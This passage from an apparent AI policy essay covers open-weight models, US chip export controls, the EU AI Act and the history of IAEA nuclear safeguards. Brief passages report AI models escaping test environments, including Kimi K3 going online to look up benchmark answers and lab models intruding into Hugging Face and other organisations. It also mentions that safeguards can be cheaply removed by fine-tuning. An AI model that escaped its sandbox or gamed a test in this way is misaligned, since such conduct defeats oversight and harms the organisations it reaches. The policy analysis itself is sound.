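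No foreign law required any of this. Moonshot may have been thinking of the Chinese government, which a week earlier had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot also had a reputation to repair after Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Either way, the case supports the view that developers and host states will take some precautions for their own sake.

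It also shows the limits of that view, because safety depends on the least careful developer, and Zhipu had already released GLM-5.3 with poor safeguards. Moonshot's restraint would matter much more if every developer of a comparable model did the same.

### What the chip controls cover

The United States cannot recall weights that Chinese developers have released, but it can make future models harder to produce by restricting chip exports. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Chips, unlike weights, are physical goods, so customs officers can stop them and inspectors under a treaty could count them.

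Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). They also needed one to send the chips anywhere in the world to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a data centre in a third country, and many reportedly did.

A rule in force since 19 November is meant to stop this. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the government presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce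 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that reports to the department.

The same rule repealed a Biden-era regulation that was never enforced and that included a control on exporting the weights of very advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that control among the parts removed. American policy has moved further towards controlling hardware, although the June order shows that Commerce is willing to restrict models case by case.

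A licence requirement also allows any exports that Commerce approves. Commerce approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to export records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

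These approvals are hard to reconcile with the June order. In the spring the department was licensing powerful chips for sale to China, and on 12 June it barred every Canadian and Briton from using Fable 5. There may be a strategic case for selling the chips, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. But the sales also earn American companies a lot of money, and according to step 3 of the argument for a treaty, a host state will loosen its safeguards when they are expensive.

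### Smuggled chips and copied answers

Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network, broken up by the US Justice Department by December 2025, that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of the number the Commerce Department later licensed for China in six months. One prosecution can only establish a minimum, so the true total could be many times higher.

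A larger case may follow, involving Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies had wanted to put the company on a list of suspected smugglers. It also reports that a senator has asked why the Commerce Department did not act on a classified warning in May. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for the department's records. The White House has also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. None of these allegations gives a usable estimate of how many chips China has obtained illegally.

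Chinese developers may also be able to save computing power through distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's poor results in hacking support the accusation, presumably because a model trained on another's answers will be weak where the other refuses to answer. This evidence now looks weaker, because K3.1 Pro rose from 33 to 81 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test within months, and Moonshot attributes the model's hacking ability to the company's own data and practice tasks. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

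The dispute matters because chip controls do little to stop distillation, which requires only access to the closed model. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a report that DeepSeek is having trouble with such measures. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, they will find it hard to overtake the models they copy, and the United States could slow down alone at less risk. If they do not, American restraint might let them take the lead, which would strengthen the case for joint limits.

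### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

Chinese developers are short of chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as renting computing power and distillation both become harder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also records a slight rise in its estimates of the general lag, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

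Other figures suggest the opposite. The British institute found that the gap in hacking had narrowed under the controls. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised many people in January 2025. DeepSeek is also moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, which the United States cannot withhold so easily through export licences.

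None of these numbers isolates the effect of the controls, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. The lag itself is a poor guide to their effect. Amazon faces no export controls, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, much further than Moonshot's model. Amazon may have kept better work to itself, but a lag of several months can evidently occur without a shortage of chips.

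The controls probably delay Chinese developers somewhat, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The November rule might add to the delay, though it came too late to affect any model discussed here. Tighter controls would do little about weights that people have already downloaded, except make it harder to get new chips to run them.

### Would restricting open weights make AI safer?

Some researchers think that restricting open-weight models will reduce safety. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who lose access to a model and have no supervised alternative turn to unofficial copies, offshore providers and smuggled chips, and nobody can see what they are doing. Restrictions also burden some countries more than others. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and 30 of them offer the chips needed for AI. For most other countries,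 a downloaded model is the closest thing to having their own.

Gomes adds that restrictions on open weights address only part of the problem. In one experiment he cites, researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model using the company's own customisation service, with as few as ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

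The reply is that only a closed developer can respond to misuse. OpenAI can close an account or change its customisation service, but nobody can update every copy of GLM-5.3. The safeguards on open models are also often weak to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses. Anyone who holds the weights can remove even good safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to British government research that Gomes himself cites.

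Gomes shows convincingly that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion does more harm than the restrictions prevent. Part of his evidence is a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but an office worker using an unapproved chatbot is a different problem from a criminal using a model that writes exploits. A criminal who runs downloaded weights is already unsupervised, so a ban on publishing new ones could hardly make him harder to monitor.

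Gomes's argument works better against restrictions by a single country. If the United States banned open weights, Amazon could not publish the successor to Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, would still be available for download. A ban that China joined would avoid this problem, but countries without their own developers would still depend on those that have them. Gomes would prefer built-in safeguards on chips, which could record or limit what the chips run, under an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's. This would need the cooperation of the states that make the chips.

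## The European Union's AI Act and companies outside Europe

The EU has no developer to match OpenAI or Moonshot, so rules that applied only to European companies would achieve little. Its AI Act therefore also covers foreign companies that offer AI in Europe. The EU already regulates toys and medical devices this way, requiring foreign manufacturers to meet European standards only for the products they sell in Europe. The Act binds companies directly, unlike a treaty such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds the states that join it.

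Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies the rules to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. European officials have no authority to search an office in San Francisco or Beijing, but they can fine a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe, or bar it from the market.

### What the Act requires of developers

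"General-purpose AI model" is the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as Claude or GPT. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the rules apply to them:

1. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.
2. The duties begin when a company places the model on the EU market, whether as a download, a cloud service or part of an app. A company based elsewhere must first appoint a representative in the EU.
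3. The company must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
4. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides.
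5. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Training compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce a capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it must update the threshold when technology changes. The threshold was still 10^25 operations as of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

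Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act leaves a larger gap for people who modify these models, because they take on a developer's duties only if their retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes only a few dozen examples, so it uses far less compute than that.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, and the European Commission's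 *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* adds that it can have a model withdrawn or recalled. For a large developer, losing the European market could cost much more than the fine.

A developer can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

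### What the "digital omnibus" postponed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delays apply to rules for "high-risk" systems, which are uses of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, rather than to the regulation of frontier models.

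| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

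Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the omnibus was still being negotiated, pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside testing and how the companies monitor use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not joined the Office's informal talks. These companies were apparently ignoring one of the simplest duties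 a year after the duties began.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. A Commission official counted 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. Even the larger figure is small for checking the work of some of the world's richest companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check their computing use and test results. The Act is binding and the Commission can enforce it, but verification is weak.

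The host state can also retaliate when the EU enforces its rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so nobody knows how it would respond to such a threat in an AI case.

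### When European rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules change what companies do elsewhere, even where no law requires it. She gives several conditions for this effect, including a regulator with the expertise to enforce strict rules. The most important for AI are that the European market is too valuable to give up and that a separate version of a product for Europe would be costly.

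A simple calculation shows how these conditions work together. Suppose a company would earn *R* in Europe, and complying with the rules there costs *k*. If it sells the compliant version everywhere, it loses a further *L* in other markets, perhaps because some customers there prefer the old version. If it keeps separate versions, it pays an extra *d* instead. Its gain from Europe is then:

- *R* − *k* − *L* if it changes the product everywhere
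- *R* − *k* − *d* if it changes the product only in Europe
- 0 if it leaves the European market

European rules spread only if *L* is less than *d* and *R* is greater than *k* + *L*. When a separate version is cheap, the company complies only in Europe.

Apple has responded to EU rules by changing products worldwide, changing them only in the EU, and withholding features there. The EU required phones to have USB-C charging sockets from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the iPhone worldwide in 2023, since separate hardware would have been expensive and customers elsewhere lost little. When European competition law forced Apple to allow rival app stores, which threatened its commissions, it did so only in the EU, in 2024. It also withheld its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the same law.

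Most of the leading AI developers have signed the Code of Practice, which suggests that they consider Europe valuable enough to stay. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich enough to pay for AI. But a developer short of computing power might be able to sell elsewhere what it would have sold in Europe, so leaving might cost it less than the size of the market suggests. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new Llama models that could process images to companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable European regulation, though its main objection was over data protection and not the AI Act. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that many of the issues most important to AI developers remain unclear. This uncertainty adds to *k*.

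The cost of making a separate version for Europe depends on the duty. Training a second frontier model would be extremely expensive, so a developer will usually sell the same model everywhere. If it tests that model for the Commission and fixes a dangerous flaw, customers in Brazil and Japan get the safer model too. Better security for the weights also protects everyone, because a developer can't realistically secure them only against thieves who plan to use them in Europe. The Brussels effect should therefore be fairly strong for these duties, which are the most relevant to catastrophic risk.

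It should be much weaker for rules about what a model may produce. Developers can add a filter around a model and switch it on according to the user's location, so *d* is small. Watermarks, hidden patterns that let software recognise AI-generated text, are a useful test. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will build them into text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. Anthropic could probably turn them off for customers elsewhere, so the rule will spread beyond Europe only if the company chooses to leave them on.

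### The Grok images

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. Users could upload a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them, and some of the people in the photographs were children. A commentary in Geopolitical Monitor (2026) lists governments' responses.

| Government | Response |
|---|---|
| Malaysia, Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
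| Britain | Sped up enforcement of new laws; its regulator Ofcom opened an investigation |
| France | Extended an inquiry that was already under way |
| India | Required reports on compliance |
| Brazil | Sought to have Grok suspended across the country |
| European Commission | Told X to keep its internal documents |
| California | Attorney general sent a formal demand to stop |

The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models. Instead, it opened a formal investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

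xAI said it would comply "in jurisdictions where it is illegal". This is what the calculation above predicts when a separate version costs almost nothing. The commentary takes it as proof that national action failed, and says that nobody stopped Grok. That is too harsh. In mid-January X announced that it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing wherever the law forbade them, but it also said that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes for anyone. Malaysia lifted its block later that month and Indonesia at the start of February, after X had told them about its new safeguards. Several governments acting separately thus got a partial change everywhere within a few weeks. It is hard to say which of them deserves the credit, or whether bad publicity would have been enough.

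The differences between countries still mattered. Malaysia and Indonesia could block access almost at once, but this gave them no say over how xAI designed its product. Regulators in Britain and the EU could demand evidence and impose penalties, which takes much longer. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images applied only from 2 December 2026, almost a year after the scandal began. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the EU added the ban to the Act's list of prohibited practices. Engaging in a prohibited practice carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

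Restrictions by location also fail to protect a country's residents from users elsewhere. Malaysia's block stopped people in Malaysia from using Grok, but someone in another country could still upload a photograph of a Malaysian woman. To protect her, the rule would have to apply wherever the user was. A treaty with a common definition of illegal images could help, but so could similar national laws in enough countries, and unusually many governments agreed that these images were wrong.

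### What market access cannot reach

Market access is a good way to regulate products that Europeans can buy. It also gives the EU some influence before release, because a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, and it may bring earlier warnings. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that in July both companies told the Commission about intrusions by their models before they told the public. Australia had no comparable law, and OpenAI did not tell it about June intrusions until September. The incidents differed, so the comparison is weak evidence, but a duty to report presumably helps.

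Those same intrusions are now a test of how far the Act applies inside a laboratory. During testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily sent documents to the AI Office. The Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

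The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. The Commission could also argue that the exemption might not cover any model that was already on sale in Europe. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

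The Act is harder to apply to models that a company uses for its own work and never sells. A developer might, for example, keep its most capable model to itself and use it to design the next one. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers this. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product sold to others. Its earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models. However, the Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads that exemption narrowly, as excluding models used to develop commercial products.

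All of Pistillo's arguments for covering internal systems depend on some link with Europe, such as staff in a European office who use the system or receive its output. A company could avoid most of these links by keeping the model and everything it produces in California. The model might still be covered under the Commission's test if its work were essential to a product sold in Europe, but the Commission would first have to find out that the model existed.

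Developers can also choose not to offer their models in Europe. The Act covers downloads, so a Chinese company that publishes weights for anyone to use is probably within its scope. But if that company has no sales or property in Europe, the Commission will struggle to collect a fine, and an order to withdraw the model will not remove copies that people already have. A criminal in a third country can use one of those copies to attack a European hospital, even if nobody offered the model to Europeans. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is seeking global rules partly because incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion often cross borders.

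American law can regulate a model that stays inside an American laboratory more directly than the AI Act can. California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

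## How nuclear safeguards came about and how they work

IAEA inspectors, unlike the European officials who enforce the AI Act, routinely enter plants in foreign countries, because those countries' governments have agreed to this by treaty. Governments reached this arrangement about 25 years after the first atomic bombs, having earlier failed to agree on a much bolder one.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

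Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, called for international control before anyone had used one, as Thomas and White (2026) recount in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards to Prevent Clandestine Nuclear Weaponization*. In early 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal studied how control might work and concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so a government that owned one could switch it to making bomb material. The committee wanted an international authority to own and run the dangerous plants.

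In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, put a version of this plan to the United Nations. He added that states that broke the rules must be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted the Americans to give theirs up first and refused to surrender its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

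Any agreement between a leader and a follower may run into the same problem, because the leader wants checks in place before it gives up its lead, while the follower wants that lead gone before it admits inspectors.

President Eisenhower tried a different approach. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, he proposed an international agency that would help states use nuclear technology if they kept it peaceful. This was more an offer than a prohibition, and it appealed to governments that wanted reactors. A conference approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. The new IAEA set up in Vienna's Grand Hotel. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats a legend that visitors reached the safeguards department through the laundry room.

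The agency's powers were also modest. Under its Statute, as quoted in the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), it could check only material and equipment that it had supplied or supervised, and anything else that states asked it to check. A government that built its own reactor with its own uranium did not have to accept IAEA checks.

Meanwhile, more states were getting the bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union both disliked that prospect, and their shared interest made the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT) possible. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Its members made a bargain:

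- States without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.
- States with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them over or help anyone else get them.
- All members may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and they promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

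The treaty also forbids members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. This gave governments a practical reason to accept inspectors, since they could otherwise find it hard to buy a reactor or its fuel.

The promise to disarm is binding, but it has no deadline and no inspectors. States that renounced nuclear weapons have complained about this for decades. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and those two states still hold about 83 per cent of the world's stockpiled warheads.

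| Year | Event | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan fails | 1 |
| 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an international agency | 8 |
| 1957 | IAEA Statute comes into force | 12 |
| 1962 | IAEA carries out its first inspection in the field | 17 |
| 1968 | NPT opens for signature | 23 |
| 1970 | NPT comes into force | 25 |
| 1972 | First states conclude full safeguards agreements under the NPT | 27 |
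| 1997 | IAEA adopts the Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access | 52 |

Individual steps were often quick. Eisenhower's speech led to a working agency in under four years, and the NPT came into force 20 months after it opened for signature. Most of the time was spent waiting for the main powers to want the same thing. If an AI treaty took as long, the technology would change greatly during the negotiations, since open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in months.

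### Which states are exempt

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify, though France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. These states do not have to accept safeguards, but all five have made voluntary agreements that let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian plants. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions about these states covered only "selected facilities", and that the agreements let the states withdraw material from safeguards.

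India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only particular plants and materials in each country, under the type of agreement used before the treaty. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and now has nuclear weapons. The treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

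IAEA inspectors therefore do not count warheads. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work from arms control verification, two things AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA inspects a civilian programme inside one state, while under an arms control treaty rival states check each other by whatever methods they have agreed. The US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, but the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban works entirely from a distance.

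This distinction is a problem for proposals to create an IAEA for AI, because the NPT lets the recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons and imposes inspections on everybody else. An AI treaty that exempted the United States and China in the same way would leave out the companies that matter most. If the treaty covered them, both governments would have to accept checks that neither accepts on its nuclear weapons programme, and in that respect it would be closer to arms control.

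### The political objections to the nuclear model

AI researchers and executives often draw lessons from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman frequently mentions the IAEA when people ask him how to regulate AI. In September 2026, Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, two nuclear policy specialists, argued in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the comparison is misleading. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises the essay in Romanian. LaRoche and Panda's technical objection is that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI, and their other objections are political.

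AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. LaRoche and Panda think the bombings of 1945 turned fear into political action, whereas most of the danger from AI is still abstract to the public. They mention recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of test environments and onto the internet. These incidents alarmed Washington but did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives, so they are unlikely to sustain the pressure that lasting oversight would need.

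This objection is right about public opinion but overstates Hiroshima's role in bringing about safeguards. The Baruch Plan failed within 17 months of the bombing, while memories of it were still fresh. The NPT came more than two decades later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers and China's nuclear test had shown them that the weapons were spreading. A disaster may help to start negotiations, but Hiroshima did not settle who should disarm first. Countries created the IAEA at least as much for the promise of cheap energy as out of fear.

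AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who develops it. Governments built nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control, while private companies with strong commercial incentives are developing AI faster than governments can regulate them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* similarly contrasts an American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, with the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who decide when to release a powerful model. The harm from a model may come later, from whoever uses it.

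The former American diplomat Ivo Daalder draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he argues that private ownership is a reason to control AI like nuclear technology. He points out that no government lets a company build or sell nuclear weapons, yet companies may build AI, which the head of one of those companies compares to weapons material.

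Private ownership of AI developers is not much of a legal obstacle to a treaty. Companies run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects. The agency makes its agreements with the host state, which must then get its companies to cooperate. The June order against Anthropic showed that an American developer will obey its government within hours. The more likely obstacles are that rich companies lobby against such a treaty or that officials do not want to hold back an industry they are proud of.

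AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that, because AI is a general-purpose technology, the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading and distracts from AI's economic uses. LaRoche and Panda also contrast nuclear technology's limited uses with AI's presence in almost every industry. This breadth would be a serious problem for a treaty covering all of AI, but less so for one covering only the training of the largest models, which few organisations can afford.

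The essay's most damaging point is that inspections alone don't explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraqi and Syrian facilities, and Libya gave up its programme after long pressure from the United States and Britain. Sweden and Switzerland decided that bombs cost too much. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. States that were determined to get the bomb and could withstand the pressure, such as India and Pakistan, succeeded.

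On this evidence, the NPT would have achieved much less without a superpower prepared to pressure its allies and threaten its enemies. An AI treaty would be harder to achieve, because no outside power could put the same pressure on the United States and China. But pressure and inspections can also work together. Argentina and Brazil turned away from nuclear weapons after they became democracies, mostly for reasons of their own. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to check each other's nuclear material and made an agreement that also brought in the IAEA. Inspections let each country see that the other was keeping to the restraint both had already chosen, which is what the parties to a trust dilemma need.

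The essay also argues that the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck. Its examples, as given in Minval Politika's Russian translation of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, come from the Cuban missile crisis. American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had there, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. These events are a good reason not to be complacent about deterrence, but they are not evidence against IAEA inspections, which were never meant to stop a superpower from using weapons it already had.

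In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. The two tasks overlap, however, because a government that cannot find out what its own developers are doing cannot make reliable declarations to inspectors.

### Could an AI agreement start small and grow?

Supporters of the nuclear model can reply that its early safeguards were also narrow and had gaps. The first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The IAEA extended them to larger reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. Even then, as Thomas and White note, safeguards mostly applied to particular supply deals and did nothing about weapons programmes outside them. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the later history into three stages: adaptation to the NPT, a more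 integrated system after 1991, and finally an approach that assesses each state as a whole. On this view, an AI agreement with a few members and a few simple rules would be a normal start.

The history supports this reply up to a point. Nobody in 1957 could have written the inspection manual of 2026, and the agency learned much of what it knows through practice. But the system grew slowly, and some of the biggest changes came only after Iraq, North Korea and others had exposed its gaps. If an AI treaty also improved only after a major violation, that violation might be much harder to undo.

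States also accepted early nuclear safeguards in exchange for technology. A state that wanted a reactor in the 1960s needed a foreign supplier, and the supplier could insist on inspections. Any state can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without promising anything in return, so an AI agreement would have to offer things that suppliers can still withhold, such as advanced chips or access to closed models. It would appeal most to states that cannot make their own.

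### How much material, and how soon

The NPT's inspection system depends on the fact that a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it from the spent fuel.

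To decide how much missing nuclear material should worry inspectors, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of that amount, depending on how much work it would take to make the material usable in a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection-time goal |
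|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The uranium figures refer to the mass of uranium-235 in the material, so a significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kg enriched to 20 per cent. For uranium enriched to 4 per cent, the higher figure of 75 kg applies, which makes a significant quantity nearly 1.9 tonnes. The IAEA can relax some of the time goals for a state in which it has found no sign of hidden activity.

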